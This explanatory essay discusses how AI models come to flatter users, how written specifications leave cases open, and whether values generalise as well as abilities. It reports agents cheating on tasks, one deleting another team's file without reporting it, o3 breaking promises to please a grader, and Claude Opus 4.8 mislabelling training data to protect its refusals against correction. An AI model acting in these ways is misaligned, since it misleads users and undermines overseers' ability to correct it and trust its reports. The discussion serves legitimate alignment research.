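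This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and found differences that could have encouraged flattery. The thumbs data are a plausible cause of the change, but the episode doesn't show how much they contributed.

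### How a taste for agreement becomes a general rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how raters' bias towards agreeing with the user can spread to questions the raters never saw. If one user thinks a diet works and another thinks it doesn't, biased raters will prefer answers that agree with each user. Balancing the data between the two sides therefore doesn't remove the bias, and a reward model can learn to reward agreement on any subject.

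Raters do seem to have this bias. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Optimisation then determines how far the bias affects behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. For the best policy under the KL penalty,

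change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and all answers of the same kind get the same score. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a gap of about 0.41 points between the two kinds.

| Share that agrees before optimisation | After, with β at 1 | After, with β at 0.1 |
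|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little room for this effect when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks, because p is then close to zero. But strong optimisation can still have a large effect when p is small, as the bottom row of the table shows.

However, a majority preference for agreement among raters isn't enough to produce the effect. Under weak optimisation, the effect depends on the average log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, and a reward model that fits these choices scores corrections slightly higher on average. Including some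 cases where agreement would be plainly disastrous may therefore offset a mild preference for it in the rest of the dataset.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so they hadn't learned a blanket rule in favour of agreement, but their error rate was still high for questions with known answers.

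Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons are such a case, because users rate the answers to their own prompts.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at its original level for any β. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often implicit, and must know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

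### How common it is, and where

Many tests of sycophancy use questions with a correct answer, but people often want advice on questions that have none. Cheng, Yu and colleagues therefore built ELEPHANT, a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much. They found high rates in all 11 models they tested. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

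The largest measurement from ordinary use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It used one automatic classifier to find roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life, and another to detect signs of sycophancy, such as Claude giving way when challenged or overpraising an idea.

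It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

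Anthropic suspects that Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships partly because users put pressure on it. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point, so most of the difference must come from something else. Users' one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, may be a cause, or pushback may have a stronger effect in these conversations.

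Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against its constitution. Claude Opus 4.7, trained with these scenarios, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in the other areas of personal guidance. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older one had already been sycophantic. This is encouraging evidence that correcting a model on one topic can improve it on others. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement.

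These rates aren't comparable because the studies count different things as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) also objects that the word implies an attempt to win human approval, while most studies measure sycophancy without involving people.

### Bad evidence, or a harmless preference carried too far

Sycophancy is a failure to generalise only if raters rewarded something harmless, such as warmth, and the model extended it to cases where they would have wanted a correction. If raters rewarded sycophancy itself, the model learned the rule correctly from bad evidence.

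Several results favour the first explanation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* includes two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. The participants rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The users in OpenAI's trial also liked the flattering update. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling.

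People may also be unable to tell when agreement is hurting them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a sycophantic assistant made people more confident that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. It also describes a study which found that such an assistant could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Someone who rates the conversation as soon as it ends won't have seen most of these effects.

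The second explanation also has some support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used four studies to develop a questionnaire that divides sycophancy into three facets. People tended to view a model positively when it showed excitement, but not when it was obsequious. The paper also found a link between sycophancy and empathy. A model trained to be warm could therefore pick up obsequious habits that its raters never wanted, much as a model trained on detailed answers can learn to pad them.

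A developer could test the two explanations by showing raters the trained model's most flattering answers. The evidence was bad if raters still choose those answers, and the model is applying the rule too far if they reject them. OpenAI's user trial came close to this test, but it relied on totals, so a model that pleased people slightly in everyday conversations and did harm in a few serious ones would still have scored better overall.

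Both explanations can also be true. In the 60% example, raters mildly preferred agreement, and optimisation turned that preference into agreement 98% of the time. The reward model captured the raters' preference accurately, but few of them would have asked for an assistant that almost never corrects anyone. Less optimisation would help reduce the excess agreement. Changing the preference itself requires another standard, such as the constitution that Anthropic used for grading, because more comparisons from the same raters would only confirm it.

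### Where written rules leave the answer open

A written standard helps only as far as it settles the case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that it doesn't settle. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

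Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and there was substantial disagreement across most of the models in more than 70,000.

Models from different companies can be expected to disagree, since the companies want different things from them. Comparing five OpenAI models is more informative, because all five were meant to follow the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and had three language models judge, by majority vote, whether the responses complied with the spec.

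| Scenarios | All five models complied | None of the five clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five very different responses all fail to meet the specification, it may contradict itself. For example, some requests for risky information could also serve legitimate research. Refusing them would break the instruction to assume good intentions, but helping would break the safety rules. The evidence isn't conclusive, because five models from one company could share a fault in their training.

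In 17.9% of cases, the models favoured quite different values and the judges passed every response. In one of these cases, a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models declined to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others just refused. The specification gave no reason to prefer either response.

The judges also disagreed about what the specification meant. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance, given how often each one found fault. That puts them 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a response that provided one because the course contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 found the response inaccurate because it left out well-established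 theories.

These are Hart's doubtful cases, and the specification's writers often hadn't decided what they wanted in them. The models still had to answer, and their answers tended to differ by company. Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these habits could come from pretraining, from later training data or from the specifications themselves.

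The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the 70,000 disagreements don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

### Cheating that may have another cause

Not every fault in a released model comes from human preferences. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

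Developers often train agents by rewarding completed tasks, using a program to check the results. An agent can learn to pass the check without completing the task, even if no human ever preferred that behaviour. The tracker measures how often agents cheat, but not why, so neither a high rate nor a low one is evidence of how well rules learned from preferences generalise.

### What observation cannot settle

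The same uncertainty about causes affects most evidence from released systems, because developers keep most of their training data secret. Outsiders can see that an assistant flatters people, but they can't check whether its raters rewarded flattery, so they can't choose between the two explanations. The public learned how OpenAI had used the thumbs data because the update failed, and OpenAI admits that its release notes said too little about the changes.

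Public reports of failures are also a poor guide to how common they are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which it labels as reports, not verified events. Sycophancy appears in 9.1% of them, but this isn't comparable to Anthropic's 9%, which is a share of conversations rather than complaints. The complaints come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers are more likely to report a deleted file than flattery.

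People report failures far more often than they report an assistant correctly extending a rule to an unfamiliar case, so a collection of failures can't give a failure rate. Random samples like Anthropic's avoid this problem, but usually only the developer can draw them. Anthropic's classifier also had to judge from the transcript alone, which rarely shows whether the absent partner was in the wrong or what the user did next.

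## Whether values extend to new cases as well as abilities do

Some researchers argue that abilities carry over to new situations better than values do. Their argument draws on cases like assistants that flatter their users but can still understand questions and write fluent answers, and the CoinRun agents that kept dodging obstacles while ignoring the coin. Others argue that values carry over better. In this debate, a model's values are whatever it steers towards across many situations, and "wanting" something means only that.

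The claim that abilities generalise further than values can mean two things. The first is that training tends to produce broad abilities but not the intended values, even on familiar cases. The second is that a model can learn the intended values but lose them in new conditions sooner than it loses its abilities. Evidence for the first does not necessarily support the second.

### Almost any task rewards ability

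People who doubt that values generalise as well as abilities point out that a developer can make serious mistakes in training and still end up with a more able model. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model will be poor at weather but will have learned a lot of Spanish and many facts. A model that cheats on a coding test may become a better programmer by finding the loophole.

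Fewer training signals push a model towards human values than towards abilities, because a signal does so only if it refers to those values and gets them right. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, an agreeable model scores higher than a sincere one, and training selects against the sincerity the developer wanted. Pessimists extend this argument to subtler motives. A model with humanlike empathy might spend some of its reasoning on whether solving yet another calculus problem helps anyone, so training would favour a slightly more focused model without that concern.

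The GPT-4o update showed that the sincerity example is realistic, but the example supports only the first claim, because the raters' evidence was already wrong on familiar cases. The empathy example is more speculative. Training finds a model that the network's inductive bias makes easy to reach, rather than the best-scoring model possible, and a tiny advantage in score may not affect which model it finds.

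Teaching values also seems to require less precision than this argument assumes. Training Claude to advise users on their dilemmas made it less likely to blackmail anyone as an agent, so supervision doesn't have to match every situation exactly. But the insecure code experiments show that bad values can spread just as broadly. Values and abilities therefore still differ, though less than the argument suggests, because poorly targeted training usually still teaches a model something useful but can make its values worse in general.

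### The world corrects a mistaken calculation

The pessimists' second argument is about what happens after training. If most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers starting with 2, the model might learn to start its answers with 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, it would then answer 2.699. If it checked by raising 10 to that power, it would get 500. If it didn't check, it might discover the mistake when its code failed or its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm made no sense. Whatever the model is trying to achieve, it has a reason to find the error.

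If raters slightly favoured answers that kept users coming back, a model might learn both to be kind and to make people psychologically dependent on it. It might detect the second tendency in its own behaviour, but no code would fail because of it. Whether the model tried to change would depend on its existing values, including the faulty one, so it could just as well decide to drop the kindness.

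Pessimists see the same difference between abilities and values in people. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from predators but is a nuisance in a maths exam, so students try to stay calm. Sexual desire led our ancestors to have children, but people who use contraception don't usually feel they should bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

This is the better of the two arguments because it concerns new conditions, but it needs some qualification. Abilities are corrected only where there is feedback on results, and a model that gives bad pension advice may never receive any. Most deployed models also have fixed parameters, so a model that catches its logarithm mistake in today's conversation will still be prone to it in tomorrow's. Values also get some outside correction because people object to bad behaviour, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days.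 But that correction came from developers who could replace the model, and users who have become dependent on an assistant may be the least likely to complain.

A model might also notice that two of its values conflict and revise one of them, as in reflective equilibrium. That would make its values more consistent, but the revised values could still lead the model to foster dependence consistently.

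### When the concepts change

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) gives a different reason to expect an asymmetry. Stuart Armstrong, who is seeking funds to work on the problem, starts from the features an agent uses to describe the world, such as people, money or temperature. People also state goals in terms of these features. Sometimes the features stop fitting, because the world has changed or the agent has found a better description of it. Armstrong calls this model splintering. His examples in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), are energy and inertial mass, concepts that belonged to a Newtonian universe.

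An agent that only needs to predict and influence the world can freely change the features it uses to describe it. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, because their new descriptions worked better. An agent instructed to avoid human suffering has less freedom. It might predict people's behaviour well by describing them purely as arrangements of atoms, without any concept of suffering, but to follow the instruction it would still have to work out which arrangements count as suffering.

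An agent faced with an unfamiliar case, such as a computer simulation of a human brain, could learn everything about how the simulation behaves and still not know how much weight to give its apparent distress. Armstrong argues that unlimited observation and computation would be enough to get the facts right, but that extending values to new cases also involves moral choices. Hart made a similar point about lawmakers, who cannot have decided what they want in circumstances they never imagined.

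Armstrong concludes that extending values is strictly harder than extending empirical concepts, and that skill at extending concepts probably won't help with extending values. The first conclusion is plausible, because an agent has to understand a new situation before it can judge it. But that also counts against the second conclusion. Deciding whether insects suffer takes knowledge about insects, so a better scientist has an advantage. Armstrong's reason for doubt is that an ability inside the AI is no use unless it becomes part of the AI's goals, but this is a point about motivation.

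He divides the task into three skills. For example, an assistant that pays an elderly man's bills might find that the man has begun to approve large gifts to a new friend.

1. The assistant has to notice that the situation is new in a way that matters to his values. A redesigned bank website is also new, but it doesn't matter in this way.
2. It has to choose the relevant concepts. "Generosity" suggests paying, while "undue influence" or "failing memory" suggests caution.
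3. It has to reach a good decision, perhaps to delay the payment and ask him about it, and then improve that decision in the light of criticism and outside feedback.

Language models can already discuss a dilemma sensibly once somebody has described it in the right terms, so the first two skills are probably the weaker ones. The tests of reward models gave some evidence that the first skill is weak, since confidence was a poor indicator of whether text was unfamiliar. Armstrong mentions an image classifier that saw wolves only against snow and then labelled any animal on a light background a wolf. More photographs would fix the classifier, but he objects that this just turns unfamiliar cases into familiar ones.

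### What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Armstrong also claims that strong generalisation, the ability to cope with really new situations, is uniquely human, and that language models lack it and will probably never develop it. This is hard to reconcile with what models did in mathematics in 2026:

- In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Several mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.
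- In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, but had found a different new result while trying.
- In September, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds.
- In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

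No model could have copied these results from its training data, because nobody had found them before. Armstrong could reply that Claude had human help with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. Armstrong could add that the rules of mathematics stay fixed in a way that everyday circumstances don't. That would defend only a narrower claim about practical situations, not the general one.

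These results measure ability, however. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, and whether it accepts one doesn't depend on why the model wrote it. Nothing comparable can check whether a model has extended the concept of suffering sensibly. The results also fit the pessimists' second argument, since they come from a field where mistakes are unusually easy to catch. Armstrong says his proposal doesn't depend on the claim about language models. He thinks that if the claim is wrong, research on values becomes more urgent, because models will get better at empirical generalisation anyway.

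### Concepts that models already have

Optimists point to progress since 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom could see no practical way to define happiness for a computer. Programming languages had no such concept, and any definition would have needed further definitions. A language model learns the concept from the many ways people use the word, before any preference-based training begins. If a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to live on, an assistant can work out that the dog probably died and suggest asking a parent. Optimists conclude that getting human values into a machine is now tractable, though not yet solved.

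In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argues that concepts such as honesty are more likely to shape a model's motives because the model grasps them early. This weakens the analogy with contraception. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas a developer can train a model towards a concept of honesty that it already has.

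Carlsmith also thinks pessimists use the evidence selectively. If they count strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, they should count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. This is fair, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values should extend further than abilities because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. Millidge thinks the same is true of life in general, since far more people criticise outcomes than achieve them, and young children know what they want long before they are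 good at getting it.

The comparison works best when a good answer is easy to recognise. Judging a business plan may require predicting its effects over several years, which is much of the work of writing a good one. People have also misjudged simpler cases, as when raters thought the robotic hand was grasping the object. And a child may know what she wants without knowing what would be good for her or for anyone else.

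Millidge points out that a reward model is often just a small addition to a language model. This suggests that the language model's internal features already contain most of what judging requires, which supports the optimists' point about concepts. But it doesn't show that the judgments remain accurate in new conditions. Anthropic's ordinary reward model, for instance, judged behaviour in agentic scenarios poorly.

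Millidge also argues that a model can be cautious about values by assuming an outcome is bad when it is unsure whether the outcome is good. This resembles the pessimistic estimates that Zhu and colleagues studied, and it has the same limitation, since the model must be able to detect its own uncertainty. Millidge also accepts that a policy optimised directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points, and admits not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error.

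### Knowing what people would approve of and acting on it

Even if judging does generalise further than doing, a model that judges well may still behave badly. Carlsmith mentions the saying that "the genie knows but doesn't care", and Armstrong distinguishes an AI that knows what people would think best from one that does it. Robert Wiblin observes, in his introduction to an interview with Max Harms, that people can understand what evolution selected them for and not care.

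Most of the evidence that language models understand human values shows that they know what those values are, but in several experiments described earlier, models had this knowledge and didn't act on it. The model that had read the shipping charter often quoted it but still chose the cheapest crew. Models trained on a constitution understood its rules well enough to argue that they didn't apply.

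A researcher can measure this gap by using each new scenario twice, once to see what the model does and once to ask it whether an AI that did the same would be acting well. Suppose a model behaves badly in 20 scenarios out of 100 but, when asked, calls the same behaviour wrong in 17 of those 20. Teaching it better moral concepts would address at most three failures. In the other 17, it could make the right judgment but didn't act on it. Perhaps the judgment doesn't influence its behaviour, or perhaps it didn't identify the moral question until asked, which would be a failure of Armstrong's first skill.

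Optimists expect training to close this gap, because it should be easier to attach behaviour to a concept the model already has than to build a new one. Emergent misalignment gives this some support, since the models seem to have adopted a broad character that was already available. But models also learn from human writing how to please a grader. Before its safety training, o3 had concepts of both keeping a promise and pleasing a grader, and it kept or broke promises largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded.

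### A model that wants to be corrected

Optimists answer the argument that nothing corrects a mistaken value by suggesting that a developer could try to give the model one further value, a wish for people to correct it, which researchers call corrigibility. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes an argument by Paul Christiano that an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass the distortion on to any agent it built. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, even if its own idea of them was imperfect. People would then correct the model's values, as the failed bridge simulation corrects its mistakes about logarithms. The "basin" in the title is the range of imperfect starting points from which a model would move towards the right values.

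Jeremy Gillen disputes this picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its faults and fix them. Corrigibility matters in this process because an agent without it generally has an incentive to interfere.

The wish to be corrected also has to come from training, which can get it slightly wrong. A model meant to want people's correction might instead learn to want their approval, and would then correct itself towards flattery. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the basin of attraction is wide enough to include the values that training produces, which has to be tested by experiment.

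A model's other values can also conflict with corrigibility. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, often mislabelled data when the correct labels would have helped train future models not to refuse. It acted to protect a value that people might have wanted to change. Harms's proposal would avoid such conflicts by making corrigibility a model's only objective. The model would then have no moral values, so its conduct would depend entirely on the people who controlled it.

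### How exact the values have to be

Pessimism about how values generalise is more alarming if a small error in a model's values would be disastrous. Carlsmith is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will have strange motives that will lead to catastrophe. He accepts for the sake of argument that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a world of almost no value to us. But he thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power or resist being shut down, which he thinks leaves more room for error.

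Carlsmith's example is a model that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference does no harm if the two also match in the situations where lying would help the model gain power. He compares this to an image classifier with an odd concept of a cat, which can still label nearly every photograph correctly. The oddity would matter more if somebody used the classifier to search for the most catlike image possible, because the search would favour whatever the classifier overrated.

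Even if very few dishonest plans pass the test of schmonesty, an able agent that searches through enough plans will probably find one, just as best-of-N finds rare flawed responses. If dishonest plans make more money, an agent told to make money will tend to choose one. Carlsmith calls this "nearest unblocked neighbor" and regards it as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight to give the constraint, since the goal will sometimes override a weak one and a very strong one could make the agent too cautious to be useful.

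A change in a model's concepts can also undermine a constraint. Carlsmith notes that a model's concept of lying might stop applying properly if the model came to describe the world in new terms. This is Armstrong's problem, and it affects a rule against lying as much as a goal of reducing suffering.

Part of Carlsmith's answer is to limit an AI's harmful options, so that safety depends less on its motives. He thinks AI systems about as reliable as the chatbots of 2025 could safely do a lot of useful work, including alignment research. But if systems are smarter than people and have strange motives, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to gain power. His argument requires values to hold only in the dangerous situations a model will really meet, rather than in every situation, though developers still have to work out what those dangerous situations are.

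### Observations that would favour each side

A fair comparison of values and abilities would teach the same model a skill and a value by similar methods, then test both at increasing distances from the training data. Pessimists tend instead to compare models' successes in mathematics with their failures of character, and optimists tend to compare what models understand with what they can't yet do. The effect of OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI faded with distance from the training data, but the experiment with an invented programming language showed that skills can fade too. Such fading supports the pessimists only if values fade faster than skills.

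A more direct experiment could test the pessimists' argument about self-correction. A developer could plant both the logarithm habit and the tendency to foster dependence in one model, then let it examine its own behaviour and prepare data for its own retraining. Pessimists should expect it to remove the first fault much more often than the second. If it removed both about equally often, without any hint that the developer disapproved of either, their argument would be much weaker. If it removed the second fault only after a hint, the result would support Christiano's version of optimism, in which people have to supply the correction.

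Comparing successive models would also be informative. If values keep up with abilities, newer models should act against their own correct judgments no more often than older ones in kinds of situation that their safety training didn't cover. If they do so more often as they become more able, especially on long tasks that people can't easily check, the pessimists are probably right. The comparison would need scenarios that the models don't recognise as tests, and these are becoming harder to build.
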